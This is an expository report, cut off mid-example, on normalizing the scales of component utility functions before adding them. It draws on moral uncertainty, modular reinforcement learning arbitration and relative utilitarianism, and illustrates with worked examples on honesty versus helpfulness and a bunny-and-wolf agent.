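# Normalizing the scales of component utilities before summing an agent's internal values

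## Why adding utilities requires a common unit

In decision theory and moral philosophy, normalization means choosing a scale for each of several utility functions so that it makes sense to add them. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists need a common scale when they add up the welfare of different people, and philosophers need one when they ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. A single agent also needs one if it cares about several things and chooses the option with the highest weighted total of their utilities.

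This report covers the last case, where each of the several things is a component value with its own utility function. An adviser might care about honesty and helpfulness, and a government might care about incomes and forests. The model multiplies an option's score on each component value by a weight (how much that value should count), adds up the results, and selects the option with the highest total. But utility has no natural unit. Nothing in the idea of honesty or helpfulness fixes how large a step on one scale equals a given step on the other, so the choice of units does much to determine which option is selected.

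One reason to model agents like this comes from shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began to explain how values form in people and in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever computations led to reward. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* defines shards as computations in a neural network, biological or artificial, that steer behaviour and become active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives a human example: a friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile (such as the decision to tell a joke), and the person develops a "friendship-shard" that draws them towards company when the friend is near. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, one version of the theory has the network score each possible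 action by adding up the contributions of all active shards, which is close to a weighted sum. A more speculative version has the shards eventually merge into one utility function. However, the essay also questions whether shard theory is yet a theory of trained agents, because it makes too few concrete predictions. One contributor to a 2026 forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, finds that it describes current language models fairly well but expects it to fail for more intelligent ones. Whether trained networks contain component utilities therefore remains an open question. Below, "learned value" means a component value that training formed, and the arithmetic applies to it if it has a utility function.

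### Utilities from gambles

A ranking alone doesn't contain enough information to add utilities. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000. Averages of such numbers are meaningless. For example, an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of two others numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and comes out ahead.

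Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got more information out of preferences by asking about gambles. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. The smaller that chance is, the closer Bangkok is to Amsterdam in her eyes. If she is indifferent when the chance is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. She values Bangkok exactly as much as the lottery, so its utility is also 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such utilities exist for any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, including that the agent can compare any two lotteries and never has circular preferences.

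The 0 and the 1 were free choices. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same indifference puts Bangkok at 4, and the new numbers equal four times the old ones plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does

u′ = a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

This change is a positive affine transformation. It alters no preference because the expected value of a·u + b for a gamble is a times the expected value of u, plus b. The change stretches and shifts every gamble's expected value equally, so the gambles stay in the same order. Conversely, two utility functions that represent the same preferences over gambles can differ only by a stretch and a shift.

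The ratio between differences therefore stays fixed. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales. But the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is 3/4 on one scale and 3 on the other, and neither figure is the right one.

A second traveller could have the same ranking and the same point of indifference. The same utility function would then fit both travellers, even if one loved Cardiff and the other found it only the least bad option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, without further assumptions we can't even conclude that the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok matters equally to both.

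Two component values within one agent are related in the same way as the two travellers. The agent's preferences among gambles judged purely on honesty determine the honesty scale except for its unit and zero point, and its preferences among gambles judged purely on helpfulness do the same for the helpfulness scale. Neither set of preferences determines how the two scales compare. The agent's choices when honesty and helpfulness conflict would be evidence of how they compare, but the sum is supposed to determine those choices.

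### What happens to the constants and the multipliers in a sum

Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the utility functions of the component values, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. The total for an option x is

U(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + …

Only differences between totals affect which option ranks highest. Adding a constant b to u₁ raises every option's total by w₁·b, so the differences don't change. Such constants therefore don't affect the choice, and nobody has to decide what would count as zero honesty.

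The multipliers are another matter. If someone multiplies u₂ by 100, its contribution to every difference grows a hundredfold while the contribution of u₁ stays put. To make this visible, let s₁, s₂ and so on stand for the units: s₂ is the number of points on the raw scale of the second value that make up one unit of the common scale. The total becomes

U(x) = (w₁/s₁)·u₁(x) + (w₂/s₂)·u₂(x) + …

Weight and unit enter this formula only as the ratio w/s, so a weight of 2 with a unit of 10 gives the same choices as a weight of 1 with a unit of 5. Multiplying every ratio by the same positive factor rescales the total but does not change the choice. With two component values, the weights and units therefore affect the choice only through a single number, w₂/s₂ divided by w₁/s₁.

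A statement such as "honesty counts twice as much as helpfulness" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. It could mean that the difference between the least and most honest options counts twice as much as the difference between the least and most helpful ones, or that a typical difference in honesty counts twice as much as a typical difference in helpfulness. An agent might choose different options under these two interpretations.

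A normalization is a rule that selects the units, which gives the weights a meaning. The rule has to cancel the arbitrary multiplier in each utility. If the numbers for some value all become 100 times larger, its unit s must also become 100 times larger, so that u/s stays the same. Many rules meet this requirement, so the choice among them is open to dispute.

### A worked example

An adviser gives equal weight to honesty and helpfulness and has five possible replies. Reply A is truthful and slightly useful, B is false and very useful, C is truthful and useless, D is false and slightly useful, and E is false and useless.

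| Option | Honesty | Helpfulness | Raw sum | Sum with helpfulness divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The raw sum is highest for B. Dividing the helpfulness numbers by 100 changes no preference about helpfulness. A is exactly as helpful as a gamble with one chance in ten of B and nine chances in ten of C on both the old scale (0.1 × 10 = 1) and the new one (0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01). But the sum with the rescaled numbers is highest for A, so the recommendation changes from a useful falsehood to a truthful reply, even though the adviser has the same two values with the same equal weights.

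Let r be the ratio w/s for helpfulness divided by the ratio w/s for honesty. Up to a common factor, A scores 1 + r and B scores 10r. C, D and E can never win, since A is at least as good as each of them on both values and strictly better on one. B therefore wins when 10r exceeds 1 + r, that is, when r is greater than 1/9. The raw sum has r = 1, so it picks B, and the rescaled sum has r = 1/100, so it picks A. Any normalization method applied to these five replies with equal weights sets a value of r, and the choice between A and B depends on whether r is above or below 1/9.

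### Moral uncertainty

Most methods for choosing a scale come from the study of moral uncertainty, which concerns a person who does not know which moral theory is true. She has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each theory. For example, she might have a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only consequences matter and 0.4 in one that includes strict duties. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) describes the most common proposal, that she should maximize expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness according to a theory is the net strength of the reasons in its favour if that theory is true. Its expected choice-worthiness is the sum of its choice-worthiness on each theory, weighted by her credence in that theory.

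For this to work, the strength of reasons must be measurable by degree within each theory. The three philosophers assume that it is, citing the ordinary thought that the reasons against murder are much stronger than the reasons against lying, so the gap between a permissible act and a murder is much wider than the gap between a permissible act and a lie.

The formula is a weighted sum, with credences as the weights and choice-worthiness in the role of utility, and it too lacks a common unit. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Adopting it would be wrong on the average view, but rejecting it would be wrong on the total view, because total wellbeing would double. It is hard to see how one could determine which wrong is worse. This is the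 problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are never possible, or, in John Broome's case, almost never, and they take this as a strong reason to reject maximizing expected choice-worthiness. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord observe that a defender needs only differences in choice-worthiness to be comparable across theories, not absolute levels. Absolute levels don't matter here for the same reason that adding constants to the component utilities is harmless.

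The mathematics of moral uncertainty applies unchanged to component values, but the interpretation carries over less smoothly. In moral uncertainty, the weight w in the ratio w/s is a credence, a probability that stays the same whatever unit anyone later adopts for the theories. The weight of a component value is often not fixed independently of the unit in this way. Someone who infers weights from an agent's behaviour will recover only the ratios w/s. Also, at most one of several rival moral theories is true, whereas an agent holds all of its component values at once.

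Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord come close to the second case in a footnote that they label speculative. They suggest that their methods might also serve to combine incommensurable goods, whose values have no common measure. For example, a government might have to decide whether to fund development programmes that would improve people's wellbeing but damage the environment. It could put its welfare function and its environmental function on a common scale, so that it reaches a decision and gives each value equal consideration. This amounts to summing component values, but the arguments in the body of their paper concern theories.

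### Three aims

Whether one scale is better than another depends on what the scale is for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible aims and do not choose between them.

Someone may choose a normalization because they think it reflects how the utilities actually compare. For example, someone who gives all people the same range of utility might believe that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them and everyone's worst equally bad. This belief is a sort of factual claim, and it could be false.

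The aim may instead be fairness. In that case true comparisons may well exist, and the proposal is to depart from them. The standard illustration is the utility monster, a person whose preferences are so strong that they would sway almost every collective decision. A society might reasonably scale that person's numbers down. Similarly, all moral theories might assign the same stakes to some uncontroversial case, which would fix the true exchange rate between them. One might still want to adjust that rate because a theory on which most decisions have enormous stakes would otherwise have too much influence. The paper includes a good objection to this adjustment. It is not clear that one can be unfair to a theory in the way one can be unfair to a person, and if little is at stake according to some theory, the calculation ought to reflect that.

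The remaining aim is to impose a scale where none exists. In range voting, for example, each voter scores the candidates between the same two limits. The limits are there to make the result equitable, and nobody has to believe that a full score from one voter expresses the same intensity of preference as a full score from another.

When applied to an agent's own values, these aims call for quite different evidence. If the aim is to report a true comparison, the evidence has to come from the agent. If an adviser reliably gives reply B over reply A, and its choices really do follow a weighted sum, then its r is above one ninth, and a normalization that yields a lower figure misdescribes it. If the aim is fairness, someone has to explain why a value that the agent holds strongly should count for less than it does, and the objection about theories seems to apply to component values with at least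 equal force. If the aim is to impose a scale, no discovery about the agent could show the scale to be mistaken, so one can judge a rule only by general principles and by the choices it leads to, including whether a single value determines nearly all of them.

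## How one value with large numbers controls the sum

Suppose an agent compares two options, x and y. For each component value, take the utility of x minus the utility of y and multiply it by that value's ratio of weight to unit. The result is the value's weighted difference:

dᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ)·(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

The weighted difference is positive if x scores higher on that value and negative if y does. The agent chooses x if the weighted differences add up to more than zero. One value decides the choice on its own if its weighted difference is larger than the combined weighted differences of all the values on which the other option scores higher. For instance, the adviser's reply B is 9 points more helpful than reply A but 1 point less honest, so helpfulness decides if the raw numbers are weighted equally.

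A value dominates an agent if it meets this condition in nearly every choice where the agent's values conflict. The other values then affect the outcome only when the options score equally or almost equally on the dominant one.

A low weight looks like an obvious safeguard. Take two values with fixed units, and give one of them a weight of p and the other a weight of 1 − p. Let D be the difference between the options on the value with weight p, and d the opposing difference on the other value. The value with weight p decides the choice if p·D is greater than (1 − p)·d, that is, if

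D/d > (1 − p)/p

With a weight of 1%, the value decides a choice only if D is more than 99 times as large as d. With a weight of one in a million, D has to be more than 999,999 times as large. Lowering the weight raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If D can't exceed some limit, a low enough weight will keep the value from deciding any choice in which d is sizeable. But if D can grow without limit while d can't, the value will decide at least one possible choice at any weight above zero.

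Someone who designs an agent can adjust the weights freely. If one value's numbers are 100 times too large, the designer can divide its weight by 100. But in moral uncertainty, each weight is a person's credence in a moral theory, and she can't honestly lower it just because that theory keeps determining the result. For this reason, philosophers of moral uncertainty have produced the most extreme examples of one theory dominating the sum.

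### Three cases from moral uncertainty

The scales of average and total utilitarianism differ by a factor equal to the population. If each of n people gains one unit of wellbeing, the average rises by 1 and the total rises by n. Adding the two theories together requires choosing a population size at which a gain counts equally under both. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes two such choices, which lead to opposite results.

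The simplest way to put average and total wellbeing on a common scale is to use a world with one person, where the two are the same number. Suppose a policy would add 1 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 to a world of 8 billion people with a wellbeing of 10, without affecting anyone already alive. Total wellbeing would rise by 5 billion, while average wellbeing would fall from 10 to about 9.44, a loss of 0.56. For a person with 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.56, or about 0.55, and the expected gain is 0.01 × 5 billion, or 50 million. By this comparison she should adopt the policy, although she is almost certain that it is wrong. Total utilitarianism would outweigh average utilitarianism in much the same way in nearly every real decision that affects the size of the population.

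If the theories instead agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, one unit of average wellbeing counts for as much as 10¹⁰⁰ units of total wellbeing, and the gain of 5 billion shrinks to 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Even a person with a credence of 99% in total utilitarianism should then reject the policy, because her 1% credence in the average view contributes an expected loss of 0.0056. Her credences do matter at some population sizes between these extremes. If the theories agree about worlds with 8 billion people, the gain is 0.625 and the loss is 0.56, so the theory she finds clearly more probable determines whether she should accept the policy.

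The next case involves a theory that hardly anyone would take seriously. A person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has a credence of 0.0001% in a view on which she must not lie unless the lie brings a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. (The paper uses this near-absolutist view because it is hard to express a strict ban on lying in numbers at all.) This time there seems to be a natural common unit, because saving a life is good on both views. If a life counts equally on both, a lie that saves n lives is worth n according to utilitarianism and n − 10¹⁰⁰ according to the near-absolutist view. Its expected choice-worthiness, compared with not lying and saving nobody, is

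0.999999·n + 0.000001·(n − 10¹⁰⁰) = n − 10⁹⁴

She should therefore refuse to lie unless the lie saves more than 10⁹⁴ lives. If her credence in the near-absolutist view drops by another factor of a million, the lie must still save more than 10⁸⁸ lives. Her credence would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ before she could lie to save one person. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call such views "fanatical" and consider it perverse to give them this much influence.

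Stuart Armstrong, who worked on normalization with the same three philosophers, goes further in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He imagines someone who can create one, a thousand or ten thousand people in an otherwise empty universe. This person has some credence in average utilitarianism, some in total utilitarianism and a very small credence in "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier is about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰. No credence ordinarily called tiny, such as one in a trillion, is small enough to offset that multiplier, so creating ten thousand people wins by a huge margin.

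Lowering a theory's weight also does little to limit its influence in this example. The multiplier doubles with each additional person, so adding one person at the same average utility offsets a halved credence in exponential utilitarianism. Armstrong concludes that one has to normalize the utilities before adding them, because otherwise the theories that favour large populations dominate the sum.

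### Modules trained on separate rewards

Computer scientists met the same problem in artificial agents. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate action values, or Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking it in a given situation, with later rewards counting for less. In modular reinforcement learning, separate modules learn Q-values for separate goals, and the agent adds them:

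Q_joint(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent then takes the action a with the highest total in situation s. The modules resemble component values, with the advantage that the experimenter knows each module's scale, because it comes from the rewards.

In his doctoral thesis, Mark Humphrys studied a system in which modules compete according to how much each would lose if another module's action prevailed. He proved that adding a constant to all of a module's rewards changes nothing, as in a weighted sum, and that scaling them all up by the same factor leaves the module's own preferred actions unchanged but makes it stronger in the competition. Humphrys compared this scaling to changing the "unit of measurement" of the rewards.

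*Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives a small example of how a value with large numbers can control the sum. A bunny, a wolf and some food are in a row, from left to right. The bunny has two modules. FindFood gets a reward of 1 for reaching food and −0.1 for each step without it. AvoidWolf gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for each safe step. Rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. If the bunny moves right, it approaches the food but meets the wolf.

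| Q-values | Move right | Move left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 for right |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 for left |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.57 | 1.17 for left |
| FindFood with rewards × 10 | 8.00 | 6.20 | 1.80 for right |
| Sum with FindFood × 10 | 7.60 | 7.15 | 0.45 for right |

With the original rewards, the bunny moves left and survives. When Simpkins multiplies the FindFood rewards by 10, the bunny moves right and the wolf eats it. (The dissertation has 0.72 where the table has 0.62, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect either choice.) By the condition for deciding a choice, any multiplier above 7.5 (1.35/0.18) has the same result.

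Perhaps a cleverer rule than addition would avoid the problem. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no rule can do everything one would want. They treated the modules as a small society and the selection of an action as a vote. A good arbitrator, meaning a procedure that turns the modules' preferences into one action, should then meet five conditions:

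- It works for any possible set of modules.
- If every module ranks action A highest, the agent takes action A.
- The choice between A and B doesn't depend on whether some other action C is available.
- Rescaling one module's Q-values doesn't change the agent's action.
- No single module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no procedure meets all five conditions. The proof uses the same reasoning as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no ideal voting system exists. If a third action, C, must be irrelevant to the comparison between actions A and B, the arbitrator can use only each module's Q-values for A and B. If rescaling and adding constants must also be irrelevant, the size of the gap between those two Q-values carries no information, because rescaling can make it any size. The arbitrator then knows only which action each module ranks higher, and Arrow showed that rankings alone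 aren't enough to meet the remaining conditions.

Adding raw Q-values violates the condition about rescaling. Normalizing them first, for example by giving every module the same spread over the available actions, satisfies that condition but makes the choice between A and B depend on C, because C can change the spread. Armstrong reports the same limitation for the normalization methods he studied. Adding an option can reverse a choice between two others, but this is therefore not an objection specific to any one method that uses the available options to set the scale.

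Bhat and colleagues proposed dropping the ban on dictators and adding a special module to arbitrate between the others, but they left open how it would work. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) supplied an algorithm, Arbi-Q, and tested it in a small grid world. More food appeared elsewhere whenever the bunny ate, and the bunny reappeared in a new place whenever the wolf caught it. The FindFood rewards were the same as in the example above, and AvoidWolf received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each safe step. Simpkins and Isbell measured performance separately from these rewards, scoring each step 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for finding food and 0.5 for avoiding the wolf without eating. They paused training at regular intervals and averaged the score over 1,000 test runs.

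They then multiplied the AvoidWolf rewards by 10, as if the programmer had borrowed that module from somebody who used larger numbers. The agent that added Q-values settled at a clearly lower score than with the original rewards. Arbi-Q showed no such decline. Its arbitrator is a reinforcement learner that uses its own reward to learn which module to give control to in each situation, and the bunny takes that module's preferred action. Since the arbitrator never uses the modules' Q-values directly, their scale doesn't matter.

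Arbi-Q's arbitrator received the test score as its reward, but the agent that added Q-values did not train on that score, so the comparison between the two methods is less informative. This doesn't undermine the main finding about scale, which compares the agent that added Q-values with itself before and after the change.

Arbi-Q also requires the programmer to write a reward for the agent as a whole, and this reward has to encode how much danger a given amount of food is worth. The modules' own rewards don't include this trade-off. An agent that has only its component values, and no further value that ranks them, therefore can't use Arbi-Q.

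*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arbi-Q was again insensitive to the reward scales, but learned slowly and settled on worse policies than its rivals. This happened because Arbi-Q gives one module full control at each step. In the paper's version of the bunny world, the predator follows the bunny almost everywhere. If the food module has control, the bunny may die, and if the predator module keeps control, the bunny neglects the food. Arbi-Q can't find a compromise action that is reasonably good for both goals.

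Gupta and colleagues therefore returned to a weighted sum, but with an arbitrator that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each situation. Their method handled mismatched rewards in the bunny world, a racing task and the Atari game Qbert. Like Arbi-Q, it needs a reward for the whole agent in order to learn.

Their paper also shows how hard it is to define comparable scales. Gupta and colleagues called a set of reward scales comparable if the agent that adds Q-values eventually does about as well with them as a single network trained on the overall reward, and they found such sets by trying many combinations. They could not have used this test without an overall reward. Even with the best fixed scales, adding Q-values didn't produce a good policy in Qbert. They suspect this is because the importance of each module varies too much from one situation to another.

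*Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) treats Q-values as votes and rescales them before adding them. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers one version that selects a single module at each step and another that takes a weighted average of several. Modular agents have advantages that justify the difficulty of combining modules. For example, in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) found that when an agent had to keep several internal variables in balance, one with a module per variable needed less experience and coped better with unfamiliar disturbances than a single network. Large differences in scale also cause trouble when one model trains on several rewards at once. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one reward's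 contribution to the training signal was about ten times as large as the other's until the researchers normalized the rewards separately.

### Should higher stakes count for more?

It is sometimes right for one value to dominate. In Simpkins's example, AvoidWolf also determines the choice under the original rewards, by 1.35 to 0.18, and this is the correct result because the agent would otherwise be eaten. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about their bunny world, where the bunny does well because the predator module dominates. That module gives equal value to all actions that don't lead to immediate death, so the food module needs only enough weight to break ties between them.

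In the rescaled example, a change of unit wrongly altered the choice. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a module has large Q-values because its goal matters a great deal or because its programmer chose large rewards. Simpkins describes a method by Zhang, Song and Ballard that gives control to the module whose Q-values have the largest standard deviation in the current situation, on the theory that a wide spread indicates a strong preference. He points out that this works only if the modules' rewards were already comparable.

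Moral philosophers disagree about a similar question. According to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's principle of equal say, theories in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence on her decisions, in a sense they make precise in several ways. They want to stay neutral about which theory is correct. A method for handling uncertainty shouldn't regularly lead someone to do things that are terrible according to a theory she is very confident in, whether that theory is utilitarianism, contractualism or a form of virtue ethics. Both ways of combining average and total utilitarianism fail this test, since under each, one theory can determine her choice even when she has 99% credence in the other.

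The main objection, already raised against adjusting scales for fairness, is that theories are not people and some involve higher stakes than others. Saying that someone has been unfair to Kantian ethics might mean that her credence in it is too low. But once her credence is right, fairness gives her no reason to let the theory influence her decisions more.

This objection assumes that normalization aims to report a true comparison, which requires a fact about how high the stakes are according to one theory relative to another. Equal say fits better with the other two aims, fairness and imposing a scale where none exists. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think that equal say clearly bears on both of these, but they disagree among themselves about whether it also bears on how theories actually compare.

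The objection has little force for average and total utilitarianism, because which of them has higher stakes depends entirely on the population at which they agree, and neither theory specifies that population. The objection is much stronger for the near-absolutist view. If both views assign the same value to a life, then the enormous stakes of lying are part of the near-absolutist view, and scaling them down misrepresents it. A defender of equal say can still scale them down to avoid fanatical conclusions, but she has to admit that she is overriding a true comparison. She could instead keep the comparison and reject the rule of maximizing expected choice-worthiness.

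The case for giving component values equal influence can't rest on neutrality between rival answers, because an agent that cares about both honesty and helpfulness isn't trying to find out which of them is correct. A better argument is that if a designer gives two values equal weight because she wants them to matter equally, and one of them then determines almost every choice because of its unit, the agent isn't doing what she intended. This argument applies only when somebody chose the weights with that intention. If training produced both the weights and the units, nobody decided that the values should matter equally, so one value's dominance is no evidence that its scale is wrong.

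## Giving every value the same range

The simplest normalization gives every component value the same distance between its best and worst options. For a value with utility function u, the normalized score of an option x is

û(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

Range normalization, also called the zero-one rule or the min-max rule, rescales each utility function u so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. It subtracts min u and divides by the unit s = max u − min u, where min u and max u are the lowest and highest utilities in the option set, the set of options over which the rule computes the range. Dividing by the range cancels the arbitrary multiplier in u. Subtracting the minimum is only a convenience, since constants don't affect the choice. If a value rates all options equally, its range is zero and the rule would divide by zero, but the agent can leave that value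 out because it can't affect the choice.

As with the traveller's utilities, a score of 0.1 means that an option is as good as a 10% chance of the best option and a 90% chance of the worst. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, use these scores to define strength of preference. Under this rule, each value's weight determines how much the full distance from its worst option to its best counts relative to the same distance on the other values.

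In the adviser example, honesty already runs from 0 to 1, and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, so the rule divides the helpfulness numbers by 10.

| Reply | Honesty | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (truthful, slightly useful) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B (false, very useful) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C (truthful, useless) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D (false, slightly useful) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E (false, useless) | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

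The ratio r is 1/10, just below the threshold of 1/9, so the adviser picks the truthful reply A. B would win if helpfulness had more than 10/9 times the weight of honesty. With equal weights, however, B would lose no matter how useful it was, because a reply that is the best on one value and the worst on the other always totals exactly 1, and any truthful reply that is of some use totals more. If B were 1,000 times as useful as A, for example, A would score 1.001 and B would still score 1.

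### The zero-one rule in economics and ethics

The zero-one rule dates back at least to Isbell in 1959, and economists have mostly discussed it as a fair way to compare the utilities of different people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes Amartya Sen's 1970 objection that other rules are just as symmetrical, so fairness alone is no reason to prefer the zero-one rule. For example, we could set everyone's worst alternative to 0 and scale each person's utilities so that they add up to 1. Sen's alternative reverses the adviser's choice. The honesty scores add up to 2 and the helpfulness scores to 12, so A gets 1/2 + 1/12, or about 0.58, and B gets 10/12, or about 0.83.

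Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defended the rule without appealing to fairness. He considered the theory that a person's wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. If utility only indicates where an outcome stands in someone's preferences, a person whose worst outcome has come about has no satisfied preferences. Two people in that position must be equally badly off, because the theory allows no other difference in their wellbeing. Likewise, two people whose best outcomes have come about must be equally well off. Anyone who claims that one person's worst outcome is worse than another's must be using a different idea of wellbeing.

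Hausman thought the rule's results were so implausible that they count against the preference theory of wellbeing; he didn't conclude that we should use the rule to compare people. For instance, a person who can imagine greater bliss has a higher top to their scale, so the same life satisfies their preferences less. In a forum discussion of Hausman's paper, one contributor objected that the rule would count a bacterium's change from its worst to its best state as much as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. In a short reply to Hausman, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails.

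Even if Hausman is right, his argument would establish only that 0 and 1 mean the same degree of satisfaction for honesty as for helpfulness. An agent with several values also needs to know how much fully satisfying one matters compared with fully satisfying another. A passing taste and a lifelong commitment both have scales from 0 to 1, so the weights have to express the entire difference in importance.

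Ted Lockhart applied the rule to moral uncertainty in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, the maximum degree of rightness among the possible actions should be the same for every theory, and so should the minimum. Lockhart made an exception for a theory under which all the actions are equally right, in which case they should all count as maximally right. Because the principle sets the range separately in each situation, every theory that isn't indifferent has the same amount at stake every time. A choice between two options then becomes a vote weighted by credence, in which each theory's full weight goes to the option it ranks higher, even if the difference is trivial under that theory.

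### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism, and several have tried to derive it from more basic principles. They start from a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose the members of a society, and the society as a whole, have preferences over lotteries that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

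Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that a social planner could meet his conditions and still almost ignore anyone whose tastes she considered bad, or give extra weight to people with unusual preferences.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) closed this gap with weakened versions of the axioms behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. The main change lets the intensity of people's preferences matter. An example from *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows why one might want this. One person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and α, and another gives them 0, 1 and α. Arrow's independence condition requires society to rank the options the same way for every α between 0 and 1, because neither person's ranking changes. But the third option goes from a poor compromise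 to an excellent one as α rises from near 0 to near 1. Relative utilitarianism selects it whenever α is above 1/2, because its total of 2α then exceeds the other options' total of 1.

Börgers and Choo offer a simpler proof. They write society's utility as a weighted sum of range-normalized utilities, in which each person's weight might depend on everybody's preferences. They then add three axioms:

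1. **Separability.** The rate at which the planner trades off one person's chance of their best outcome against another's depends only on the preferences of those two people. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences.
2. **Invariance.** Some alternatives are redundant, meaning that everybody considers them equivalent to lotteries over the remaining alternatives. If people change their minds about which lotteries these are, the planner's trade-offs stay the same. This turns out to make each person's weight a constant.
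3. **Anonymity.** The planner treats everybody alike, so the constants are equal.

Invariance explains why the proof leads to the range rather than another measure of spread. A redundant alternative is equivalent to a lottery over the others, so it can't be better than the best of them or worse than the worst. Moving it up or down therefore leaves everyone's range unchanged, though it can change the mean and variance of their utilities. Relative utilitarianism still violates Arrow's original condition. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out, as Arrow had, that adding or deleting a dominated alternative can affect how the method ranks the rest.

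Anonymity is attractive as a principle about people, but it doesn't carry over to component values, because an agent need not care equally about honesty and helpfulness. Brandl proves a related theorem for people who also differ in their beliefs, and without anonymity his axioms still lead to a weighted sum of range-normalized utilities, with a fixed weight for each person. An agent could likewise normalize the ranges of its values and still weight them unequally.

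Separability and invariance are harder to justify for a single agent, because they constrain how a planner would treat societies with different preferences. An agent with settled values has only one set of preferences to combine, and Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights on any scale for that set. Also, the proofs by Brandl and by Börgers and Choo require at least three people, so they don't cover an adviser with only two values.

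Karni and Weymark avoid the comparison between societies by considering a single society and adding an axiom of impartiality: if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society is indifferent too. But they measure strength of preference on the zero-one scale and acknowledge that comparing people on this scale is a normative assumption. Such comparisons treat everyone as having the same capacity for wellbeing, even if they don't. Applying the axiom to component values would mean assuming most of what it is supposed to prove.

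### Two-class values and values with rare extremes

The main objection to range normalization is that it uses only the best and worst options and ignores how the rest are distributed. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans and two values. One value is keeping a promise, which 500 of the plans do. The other is money. One plan would leave the agent with nothing, one with £100,000, and the other 998 with between £49,000 and £51,000. For simplicity, let utility be proportional to money.

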